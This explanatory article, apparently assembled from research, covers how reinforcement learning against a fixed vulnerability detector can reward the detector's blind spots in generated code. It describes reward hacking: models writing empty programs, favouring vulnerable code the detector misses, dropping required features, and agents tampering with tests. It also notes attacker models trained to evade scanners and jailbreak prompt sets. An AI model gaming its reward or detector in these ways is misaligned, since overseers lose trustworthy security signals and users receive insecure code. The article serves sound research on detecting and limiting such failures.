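# Overfitting to a fixed security detector in reinforcement learning for code generation

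## How is a security detector used to train a code-writing model?

Language models write a growing share of test and production code, and that code is often insecure (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*). One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that earned high grades. For security, part of the grade comes from a detector, a tool or model that judges whether code is vulnerable. With enough training, the model should write safer code, but it may just learn to write code that the detector passes. Here, detector overfitting means a rise in the detector's score that independent tests of security do not match. The risk is clearest with a fixed detector, one that nobody updates while the model trains.

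*From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026), a paper on predicting types of weakness in Python code, describes reinforcement learning as well established for training models to write working code, but rewards aimed at security as still scarce. Most systems that use security rewards date from 2025 and 2026, and most of the models trained this way are small.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the generator, or the policy in the reinforcement-learning literature. Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that looks up a customer by name in a database. The generator writes several programs for this prompt, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A scorer gives each program a number, called the reward. Training then updates the generator's weights to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely and programs like the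 low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with the next prompts.

A common update method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO takes each program's reward, subtracts the average reward of all programs written for the same prompt, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. It also adds a KL term, a penalty that grows as the generator's token probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the model before this training.

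The result of the subtraction and division is the program's advantage. If every program in the group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the rewards for that prompt do not change the generator. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a separate model to supply the baseline that GRPO gets from the group average. The KL term penalizes any large change to the generator, regardless of its effect on security.

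GRPO usually gives every token of a program the same advantage, so one insecure line in a forty-line program lowers the advantage of every token in it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) treats this as an obstacle to learning secure coding and uses a teacher model to pick out the tokens that deserve credit, but training still usually relies on a single reward for the whole program.

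### The reward

In its general form the reward has two terms:

R(y) = R_func(y) − λ·D(y)

Here y is the program. R_func(y) measures whether it works, typically as the share of unit tests it passes. D(y) is 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if it does not, though some systems use a graded score instead. The weight λ sets how much a flag lowers the reward.

This example uses four invented answers to the customer-lookup prompt, with λ = 1. A function that pastes the customer's name directly into the database query is open to SQL injection, because someone who types SQL instead of a name can read or alter the database. The usual fix is to pass the name separately, as a parameter.

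| Program | Tests passed | D | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes the name into the query, works | all | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Uses a parameter, works | all | 0 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Uses a parameter, fails on some names | half | 0 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Does nothing | none | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

The update correctly favours the working program with the parameter. But at this λ, the working, injectable program ranks equal to the one that does nothing. If λ is halved, it ranks equal to the half-working one. Whoever chooses λ therefore decides how heavily to penalise flagged code relative to broken code.

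"Robustness penalty" is not a standard name for the second term. Papers mostly use the term "security reward", for a score that is added when code is clean instead of subtracted when code is flagged. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version a "quality reward" because it also covers maintainability. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses "vulnerability reward". A weighted average that gives weight w to a security reward of 1 − D, and the rest to R_func, ranks programs exactly as the formula above does with λ = w/(1 − w). Under GRPO the advantages are also identical, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation removes any constant and any change of scale.

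The reward includes R_func because an empty file passes a security detector. In early experiments that rewarded quality alone, Yao and colleagues found that their generator drifted towards empty programs and bare comments. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what its designers wanted. It isn't detector overfitting, because the detector correctly found no vulnerabilities in the empty programs. The harder case is a working program with a vulnerability that the detector misses.

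### Three kinds of detector

A static analyzer examines source code without running it. Bandit, a free tool for Python, parses a program into a syntax tree and runs security plugins on it. Semgrep matches code against rules that resemble source code. CodeQL loads the code into a database and tracks data from function to function. This tracking, called taint analysis, marks the places where outside input enters a program (sources) and the operations where it can do harm (sinks), and raises an alert when data can flow from a source to a sink. Analyzers usually link their alerts to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types, in which SQL injection is number 89.

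Some flaws leave no pattern for an analyzer to match. Lunghi and colleagues list errors in business logic, missing authorization checks, and vulnerabilities that depend on what happens at run time. For example, a web shop that lets any customer open any other customer's invoice may contain no suspicious line. Wu and colleagues, who chose a learned detector for their own system, SecCoderX, also object that analyzers such as CodeQL are too slow for the thousands of programs in each training step, and that many need code that compiles, which a lone function often does not. Speed looks like an engineering problem, since Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, checked thousands of snippets in under a minute by packing many into each request to Amazon's CodeGuru analyzer.

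A learned vulnerability model is either a network trained on labelled examples of vulnerable and repaired code or a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Both can assess code fragments that do not compile, and both may recognise a weakness for which nobody has written a rule. However, they cannot observe the program running. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* that these models infer a program's behaviour from its text, and that their verdicts are sensitive to training data, prompt wording and context. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, that a tool's verdict is deterministic and independent of any model, while a learned evaluator's scores may drift as models change.

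The remaining kind of detector runs the code. It may be a set of security tests, a script that attempts an exploit, a sanitizer that halts the program on a memory error, or a fuzzer, which runs the program on many mutated inputs. A successful attack is nearly conclusive evidence of a flaw, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence of safety, because execution reveals only the flaws that the chosen inputs trigger. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) describes this as the inherent limit of dynamic methods. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) notes that fuzzing works well on buffer overflows, which corrupt memory and crash the program, but badly on flaws behind deep branches that random mutation seldom reaches. A leak of private data doesn't crash the program, so someone has to define in advance what counts as a violation.

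### Misses and false alarms

Every detector of these kinds makes mistakes in two directions. Suppose one examines 100 programs, of which 40 are in fact vulnerable:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Secure | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 16 vulnerable programs that the detector passes are false negatives. The 6 secure programs that it flags are false positives. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the detector catches, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Both figures depend on the collection of programs tested. The same detector can have quite different recall on another collection, and a generator in training changes the collection at every step.

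When a detector's output is used as the reward, a false negative fully rewards the generator for vulnerable code, and a false positive penalizes it for code that was fine. False positives can teach a model to remove code that the task requires. For example, one Semgrep rule flags web servers that listen on all network addresses. In BaxBench, a benchmark of backend applications, the task requires this setting because the tests cannot reach the server without it. Lunghi and colleagues showed analyzer alerts to three models as they wrote code, with an instruction to put the task first if the two conflicted. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. The experiment used prompting rather than training, but training on the same alerts would encourage the same behavior.

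Designers disagree about whether a detector should risk missing vulnerabilities or raising false alarms. Le and colleagues, whose FALCON system tests code by running attacks on it, withhold the security reward only when a deterministic rule has matched something that happened at run time. They give the reward in doubtful cases because they reasoned that repeated false alarms would push the generator towards over-defensive code that works less well. Yao and colleagues wanted a detector that catches more vulnerabilities, even if it is somewhat less precise, because they thought the generator would then learn to write code that is easier to reason about.

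### REAL, SecureCodeRL and PurpCode

REAL, a system by Yao and colleagues, uses PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its detector is a static analyzer that they built for 18 CWE types, which traces flows from sources to sinks. A program's reward is the average of a quality reward, which is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and a functional reward, which is its unit-test pass rate. Code that does not run gets −1.

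They also trained with each half of the reward alone, which gives a good picture of what each half does. These are the 7-billion-parameter results on SecCodePLT+, a benchmark with 164 test tasks:

| Training reward | Passes unit tests | Passes detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| Unit tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% |
| Detector only | 34% | 84% | 29% |
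| Both | 76% | 83% | 62% |

The combined reward loses almost nothing on either measure and more than doubles the share of programs that satisfy both. At least some of the improvement comes from safer code. In one database task that Yao and colleagues follow through training, the generator stops pasting user input into the query and starts passing it as parameters, which properly fixes the vulnerability. However, the detector used for the "passes detector" column was also used to compute the rewards. Only the tasks were new to the generator, so the 83% alone cannot show whether the code is safer or better fitted to that detector.

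*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses a design closer to an off-the-shelf version. Bandit's findings lower the security score, which has a weight of 0.4, while the functional score has a weight of 0.6 (λ of two thirds, in the terms used above). The functional score gives increasing credit for code that parses, runs, prints something, and passes tests. It uses these stages because the 1.3-billion-parameter generator solved so few problems outright that a plain test score gave it almost nothing to learn from. The evaluation was a pilot with 20 prompts per model, and the best variant passed at least one test on one prompt.

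Bandit flagged none of the programs in that evaluation. Every output therefore got the full security score, so the pilot cannot show what the penalty did, as Sijwali and Saha acknowledge. One reason is that the tasks were competition puzzles that read some input and print an answer, which leaves few openings for an injection. Another is that Bandit reports no issues in code it cannot parse. Only 60% of the best variant's programs and 15% of another variant's were valid Python, yet both variants scored 100% on security.

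PurpCode, by Liu and colleagues, combines more checks than either. It trains with GRPO and uses CodeGuru to detect vulnerable code, a language-model judge to detect help with malicious activity, unit tests to check correctness, a second judge prompt to detect needless refusals, and a format check. A response that fails any applicable check earns zero. The empty-program problem occurred here too, as the model learned that writing no code is always secure. A refusal therefore earns at most 0.8, while secure code earns 1.

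In all three systems, training updates the generator but leaves the detector's rules or weights unchanged.

### Two different contests

Writing on this subject uses "adversarial" for two situations that call for separate treatment.

Training can put adversarial pressure on the detector even without an attacker, because it optimises the generator against the detector's verdict. Le and colleagues warn more generally that an optimiser can improve a signal's verdict without removing the underlying vulnerability. This can happen with ordinary prompts, without anyone intending it, and without giving the generator any information about how the detector works. It requires only that some vulnerable programs earn a higher reward than others and that the generator makes enough attempts to produce the higher-reward ones.

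In the other situation, an outside attacker tries to cause harm by targeting the model, the code, or the detector. Attacking the model means writing prompts meant to draw out vulnerable code or help with a crime. Liu and colleagues prepared for this by generating about 93,000 such prompts and more than 33,000 jailbreak variants that hide the intent. Attacking the code means looking for vulnerabilities in a program already in use. Attacking the detector means disguising a vulnerable program so that a scanner lets it through. *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains a model to do this. Its attacker, Red, earns reward for evading a defender, Blue, and a check that runs the code stops Red from earning reward with programs that are merely broken.

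Security results on non-adversarial prompts do not carry over to hostile ones, or the reverse. Wu and colleagues define SecCoderX's security goal for non-adversarial prompts only, so a good score there is not evidence about hostile prompts. A model that refuses every jailbreak in a test set may still give a well-meaning developer a login page with a vulnerability that its training detector never flagged.

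## Why does training against a fixed detector reward its blind spots?

A detector's blind spot is the set of vulnerable programs that it passes as secure. Training can make a generator write more of these programs. The formula for the generator that training aims at shows why, and how much the security penalty can help.

### The generator that training aims at

Reinforcement learning with a KL term looks for the generator π that maximises

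J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

The reference generator π0 is the model before training, and π0(y) is the probability that it answers the prompt with program y. E_π[R(y)] is the average reward of the programs that π writes. The KL distance, KL(π‖π0), is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the same programs, and β is its weight.

One generator maximises J:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update, with π0 as the prior and exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof line by line. Rearranging the formula gives R(y) = β·log(Z·π*(y)/π0(y)), and substituting this into J gives J = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every π, and the KL distance is never negative, so J is highest when that distance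 is zero, which means π = π*.

With the reward from the previous section, R(y) = R_func(y) − λ·D(y), the formula becomes

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(R_func(y)/β)·exp(−λ·D(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". For a flagged program the last factor is exp(−λ/β), which is below 1. For a program that passes, it is exactly 1, whether the program is secure or the detector missed its flaw. Now compare a secure program a with a vulnerable program b when both pass:

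π*(b)/π*(a) = [π0(b)/π0(a)]·exp((R_func(b) − R_func(a))/β)

The penalty weight λ has dropped out, so increasing it cannot make b rarer relative to a. Only the functional reward can change their ratio, and it favours b whenever b passes more unit tests.

Real training only approaches π*, because it stops after a limited number of steps, GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, and some experiments set β to zero. But GRPO has the same tendency, because it gives equal advantages to a secure program and a vulnerable one that the detector misses if their test results are equal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic scorers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including its mistakes.

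### A worked example

Suppose that the untrained generator writes 100 programs for a prompt, 60 secure and 40 vulnerable. The detector flags 80% of vulnerable programs and 10% of secure ones. The penalty multiplies each flagged program's weight by exp(−λ/β), which is 0.01 when λ = 1 and β is about 0.22. The upper rows of the table give the resulting weights, and the lower rows convert them into shares of the generator's output.

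| | Before training | Penalty only | Penalty, and vulnerable code earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, passed | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Secure, flagged | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Vulnerable, flagged | 32 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Vulnerable, missed | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Total weight | 100 | 62.38 | 95.66 |
| Share vulnerable | 40% | 13% | 43% |
| Share flagged | 38% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| On-policy recall | 80% | 4% | 4% |

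In the middle column, all programs earn the same functional reward, so only the penalty acts. Vulnerable code falls from 40% of the output to about 13%, which is a real improvement. Almost all the remaining vulnerable code comes from the eight programs that the detector missed from the start. On-policy recall, the share of the current generator's vulnerable programs that the detector catches, drops from 80% to about 4%. It drops because training has removed almost all the vulnerable programs that the detector could catch, not because the detector changed or any program fooled it in a new way.

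The last column adds a functional advantage for vulnerable code, which can pass tests that secure code fails. For example, a download function that refuses paths outside its own folder fails if a test requests such a path. The column assumes that vulnerable programs earn about 0.35 more functional reward, on a scale where passing every test earns 1. At this β, that multiplies their weight by 5. Vulnerable code then rises to about 43%, slightly above where it started, but the detector flags only 1.7% of the output.

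The penalty still helps in this case, because without it the functional advantage would have raised the share of vulnerable code to about 77%. But the detector's flag rate no longer tracks how much code is vulnerable. Before training, it flagged 38% of programs when 40% were vulnerable, a close match because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. After training, it flags under 2% of programs from each generator, although one writes more than three times as much vulnerable code as the other.

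### Four routes to a clean verdict

A generator can raise its pass rate by writing real fixes, such as the parameterised queries in Yao and colleagues' work. In the middle column of the example, the share of output that is secure and passes rises from 54% to 87%.

The model can also shift towards insecure programs that it already wrote and the detector misses. In the same column, these programs go from 8% of the output to 13%, although no new kind of program has appeared. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such a shift using unit tests instead of a security detector. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, rewarding it in some runs with the roughly three original tests per task and in others with about a hundred extra tests. The runs with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more training reward, but the two groups ended only 0.20 points apart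 on held-out tasks. Among the programs that the weak tests rewarded, the share that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 steps. Untrained models already produced most of the persistent errors, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

The formula predicts roughly this result. Right and wrong programs that passed the weak tests earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the wrong ones. However, in 12 to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so these programs received all the positive advantage. Zhang's audit found that about half of the programs counted as wrongly rewarded were truly wrong, and that most of the rest had failed because of faults in the extra tests.

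In the third route, the generator drifts towards unfamiliar code that the detector judges badly. The worked example leaves this out because it assumes that training only reweights programs whose verdicts are already known. Suppose an analyzer has rules only for the query functions of common database libraries. If the generator starts writing the same injection flaw with a rare library, the analyzer will raise no alert, and the 80% recall measured on earlier code doesn't measure how well it detects flaws in the new code. Gupta and Joshi cite a learned checker whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generators it judged became stronger. That measurement compared different generators outside reinforcement learning, and the review treats a similar decline for other checkers during training as a hypothesis.

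Finally, the generator can avoid being flagged by leaving out functionality, a milder form of the empty-program problem. For example, a registration form that never stores the password contains no insecure storage for the detector to flag. The functional reward discourages such omissions only when the unit tests exercise the missing feature. If the tests check only that the confirmation page appears, the form still receives the full reward.

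A falling alert count does not distinguish between the four routes. A held-out check, which is a security test not used in training, separates real fixes from missed vulnerabilities, and thorough functional tests expose code that does too little. Researchers can distinguish a shift towards old misses from drift by sampling programs from the untrained generator, keeping those the detector passes, and checking whether they already contain the same flaws. Zhang used this kind of control.

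### Why true quality can rise and then fall

The worked example used a single value of β. Lowering β lets the generator move further from its starting point, so the table uses a series of values to show what happens as optimisation gets stronger. It keeps λ at 1 and the functional advantage of vulnerable code at 0.35.

| β | Share flagged | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38% | 40% |
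| 0.87 | 21% | 33% |
| 0.43 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.22 | 1.7% | 43% |
| 0.11 | 0.03% | 79% |

The detector's reading improves in every row. True security improves at first, while there is plenty of flagged code to remove. Once most of that code is gone, the penalty has little effect, and the functional reward keeps favouring the vulnerable programs that pass the tests.

The best-known measurement of such a curve comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against these proxies. As optimisation went on, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell,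 while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL distance from the initial model, the gold reward in their reinforcement-learning runs followed

R_gold(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is e times as large, where the KL distance is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out.

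Gao and colleagues explain the fall in gold reward with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved random noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to "extremal Goodhart", which is the drift route described above. Optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy's scores follow the gold reward less closely on those answers.

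A security detector with a yes-or-no verdict limits the damage more than these proxies do. A reward model's score has no maximum, so a stronger optimiser can always push it higher, whereas the best result a program can get from the detector is a clean verdict. Once nearly every program gets one, the penalty no longer distinguishes between programs, and any later decline in security has to come from elsewhere in the reward, as it does in the table. The curve of Gao and colleagues is a good reason to expect divergence, but its constants should not be applied to CodeQL or Bandit.

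Later work found overoptimisation outside the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the problem in reinforcement learning, in these direct methods, and in systems that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. It also claims that optimisation systematically forces a model into the evaluator's "null space", the differences between outputs that do not affect their scores. The formula for π* supports a weaker claim. The detector passes both secure programs and vulnerable ones that it misses, and the mix depends on the starting model and the functional reward.

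*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) revised the idea that quality must rise and then fall. It proved that, for a family of selection methods, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation strengthens, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof assumes a proxy that gives each answer a distinct score, which a yes-or-no detector does not. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that a proxy's errors matter only if they favour the outputs that optimisation also favours. Its example is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so choosing the best of more samples does no harm. In the worked example, the detector's errors favoured the same outputs as optimisation only when vulnerable code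 earned more functional reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimise against a proxy trained on a given amount of data. They found that with M labelled comparisons and a KL budget K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million about doubles it. The formula closely fit their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, although for the smallest proxy it was hardly better than a fit to log M. They tested selecting and reweighting samples, not reinforcement learning. If the result carries over to learned vulnerability detectors, more labelled code will only slightly increase how far a model can safely be trained against them.

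### When overfitting should be small

For a strong penalty, the formula gives a simple limit. Let g be the factor by which functional reward favours vulnerable programs over secure ones, 5 in the example. If the penalty removes practically all flagged code, training lowers the share of vulnerable code when

g < (1 − false-positive rate) / (1 − recall)

The right-hand side is the rate at which secure programs pass the detector divided by the rate at which vulnerable programs pass it. In the example it is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so a factor of 5 is slightly too large. If the detector's recall were 95%, the limit would be 18, and if it were 50%, the limit would be only 1.8.

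Staying under the limit means security improves, but the detector may still overstate the improvement, as it did when vulnerable code fell to 13% and alerts fell to 0.6%. That gap is small only if vulnerable programs the detector misses are rare compared with secure programs that pass.

A factor of 5 may well be too high for ordinary tasks. When Yao and colleagues trained on unit tests alone, the odds of flagged code rose by a factor of only about 1.2. That figure is based on alerts rather than vulnerabilities, and it is an average over tasks. The factor could be far larger on a task where the secure version is much harder to get working.

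The limit also treats recall as a fixed number, but the kind of errors behind that number matters too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studied random errors by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with a noisy checker. The paper summarises the checker by J, the share of correct programs it accepts minus the share of incorrect programs it accepts. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the results, random errors slow learning but don't change its direction as long as J is above zero. By this measure the detector in the example looks quite safe, since its equivalent figure is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

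A fixed analyzer gives the same verdict every time it sees the same code, so its misses don't average out, and a model can reliably earn reward for code with a vulnerability the analyzer misses. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built persistent errors into a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted every wrong answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. When it accepted those answers only half the time, the model stopped exploiting the error, because correct answers were rewarded every time and so earned more reward on average. Working code with a vulnerability that the detector misses has no such disadvantage, because it passes every time, as secure code does.

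The generator must also be able to find the misses. If π0 gives a program practically no probability, training will almost never sample it and cannot reinforce it. Researchers disagree about whether stronger models find more misses. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL distance. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward function stays effective as models become more capable. Their evidence comes from coding agents that could look up published fixes online or tamper with the tests, whereas Gao and colleagues' models could only write text. A generator that writes single functions has opportunities closer to those in the older experiment, but a more capable generator can write a wider range of working programs, some of which the detector will misjudge.

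Short training helps because the generator has less time to move toward the detector's blind spots, but it is hard to say in advance how short the training should be. Zhang saw no growth in wrongly rewarded programs over 400 steps, or in a continuation to 800. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe runs against a language-model judge in which half of the random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers within about 170 steps. They also cite a fixed logic checker whose score began to diverge from true performance at around step 250.

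A strong KL term has a similar effect. Raising β in the example from 0.22 to 0.43 lowers the vulnerable share from 43% to 31%, but the generator also learns less from its unit tests. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it did not raise the gold reward reached at a given KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Developers can estimate before training how many flawed programs a detector will miss. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Applying this method to security would require a trustworthy second check on the programs that the detector passes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a scorer's errors on the generator's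 own output at both the start and the end of training, because the first measurement can't reveal later drift.

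## How much insecure code do detectors miss before any training?

The limit at the end of the previous section depends on how many vulnerable programs a detector passes. Researchers have estimated that number by running detectors on model-written code and comparing their verdicts with those of humans or other detectors. None of these studies used reinforcement learning to reward a generator for passing the detector, so they measure errors that a generator could exploit, not whether any generator has overfitted to the detector.

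### Three analyzers on the same programs

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), later published as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, tested four methods for making model-written code safer. SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune the model on secure and insecure examples. CodeGuard+ changes how the model picks its tokens and adds security hints to the prompt. PromSec rewrites the prompt repeatedly until an analyzer finds no security problems in the resulting code. The study covered seven language models, from StarCoder-1B to GPT-4o, and more than 2,300 Python tasks with unit tests, taken from BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT+. Dai and colleagues ran three static analyzers, CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, on every program.

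CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs secure, whichever model or method produced them. Bearer and Bandit scored most models roughly 25 points lower. GPT-4o's unmodified BigCodeBench programs, for example, scored 99% with CodeQL, 75% with Bandit and 64% with Bearer. The gap alone doesn't show which tool is more accurate, since CodeQL may be missing vulnerabilities or the other two may be raising false alarms.

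Dai and colleagues read a random sample of programs that Mistral-7B had written with SVEN for SecCodePLT+. They give the sample size as 44, but each row of their results adds up to 42 programs, 21 of them vulnerable. They also asked two general language models to judge the same programs. The last column applies the limit from the previous section, (1 − false-positive rate)/(1 − recall), to their counts.

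| Detector | Vulnerable programs caught (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) | Largest functional advantage a strong penalty can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 | undefined |

The factor of about 1.2 calculated from Yao and colleagues' results would exceed CodeQL's limit of 1.1, although that factor comes from different tasks and a different analyzer.

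The two language models caught nearly all the vulnerable programs because they flagged almost every program. Llama flagged all 42, so a generator trained with GRPO would learn nothing if Llama's verdict were the reward. Qwen's limit of 3 is based on only the four programs it passed, one of which was vulnerable. Qwen also reported a leak through logging in a program that did no logging.

### Why estimates of recall differ so much

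CodeQL caught about 10% of the vulnerable programs in that sample, and somewhat more in an older comparison. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team that created SecurityEval, a 2022 benchmark, checked code written by GitHub Copilot. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. If every CodeQL finding was right, its recall was 25%, and otherwise it was lower. The paper also cites a recall of 79%, against manual labels, for the detector in CyberSecEval, a 2023 benchmark. That detector looks for insecure coding practices in general rather than specific vulnerabilities, and such practices may be easier for rules to detect.

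CodeQL was much more reliable in a more recent check. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read 40 generated programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. They agreed with CodeQL on 37. One of the 20 flagged programs was secure and two of the 20 unflagged programs were vulnerable, so CodeQL's precision was 95% and its recall was 90.5%.

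The recall figure is probably too high for ordinary output, because flagged programs made up half the sample. In the study's main tests, CodeQL passed about 70% of the code from unmodified models. If the error rates stayed the same, 100 such programs would include about 28 vulnerable ones that CodeQL caught and 7 that it missed, for a recall of about 80%. This estimate is also rough because it relies on two misses among 20 passed programs. The true share of passed programs that are vulnerable could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

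Even so, 80% is much higher than 10%, most likely because Sun and colleagues' rules fitted their tasks. Each prompt targeted a known weakness, and CodeQL checked the answers with queries for that weakness. Twelve of the 41 rules came from earlier benchmarks, whose creators had written them for these scenarios. They had also inspected the queries by hand and reported two errors, which the CodeQL team fixed. Dai and colleagues ran CodeQL on a broad range of programming tasks without this preparation. Recall measured on a security benchmark may therefore not hold when a developer trains a generator on broad tasks.

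### Why rules miss vulnerable code

The simplest reason a detector misses insecure code is that it has no rule for it. According to Dai and colleagues, CodeQL's rules don't cover the whole CWE list, and its rules for a given weakness can be incomplete. *SOSecure* (2025), which evaluates a method for making generated code safer, lists logic flaws, side channels and misconfigurations as outside the scope of its CodeQL check. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) adds GPT-4o as a second detector because CodeQL has difficulty with some of the 25 weaknesses the study targets.

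A detector may also have a rule for a flaw but miss it because it loses track of the data. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example from SVEN of a function that decodes an authentication token from a request header and loads it with Python's pickle library, which can execute code hidden in the data. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the function, but CodeQL did not. Tessa and colleagues attribute this to CodeQL failing to follow the data through a try/except block.

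Another possible cause is that the header reaches the function as an ordinary argument. A taint rule that starts only from recognised web requests has nothing to trace if the calling function is absent, and generated snippets often come without their callers. Bandit avoids this problem because it flags the pickle call itself, but it would therefore also flag a program that loads only its own trusted files.

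*SPLASH* (2026), a paper on locating vulnerabilities in generated code, points out that a missing check often leaves a rule nothing to match. One of CodeQL's two misses in Sun and colleagues' sample is an example. The program requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded.

Their one false positive was a CodeQL warning of a buffer overflow where a program printed a number between 0 and 1, to two decimal places, into a 100-character buffer. The rule matched a risky pattern but did not account for the text always being too short to overflow the buffer.

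Finally, some code is vulnerable only in certain applications. In Dai and colleagues' main example of a CodeQL miss, the task was to write a function that runs a backup script and logs the result. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with CodeGuard+ wrote a program that checks that the script exists, then passes it to the shell. CodeQL raised no alert, even with GitHub's extended rules for command injection. Dai and colleagues count the program as vulnerable because it never checks the script for malicious commands.

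That label is debatable, since the task was to run the script. The program is probably fine if only an administrator can choose the script, but if any visitor to a website can upload one, the visitor controls the server. The function is the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only the function cannot determine whether the code is insecure, and human reviewers may disagree too.

### The vulnerable code that current models write

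How much a detector's misses matter also depends on how much vulnerable code the generator produces. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured this in 380,800 programs that 32 models from seven families generated for the 119 tasks of the CWEval benchmark. They ran functional tests on each program and then ran it on an input designed to trigger the weakness being tested.

Among the newest flagship models, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of programs worked but failed the security test. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were insecure. In every family, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the first flagship studied.

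Two weaknesses barely improved. In nearly every model, almost all working programs for the relevant tasks were open to log injection, in which an attacker uses a line break to forge a log entry. HTTP response splitting, which exploits line breaks in a web server's headers, was almost as persistent, although GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs. Removing the line breaks fixes both. Even if the detector had a good rule for log injection, the generator would have trouble learning this fix because it would rarely sample the secure version.

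### Learned detectors and patched code

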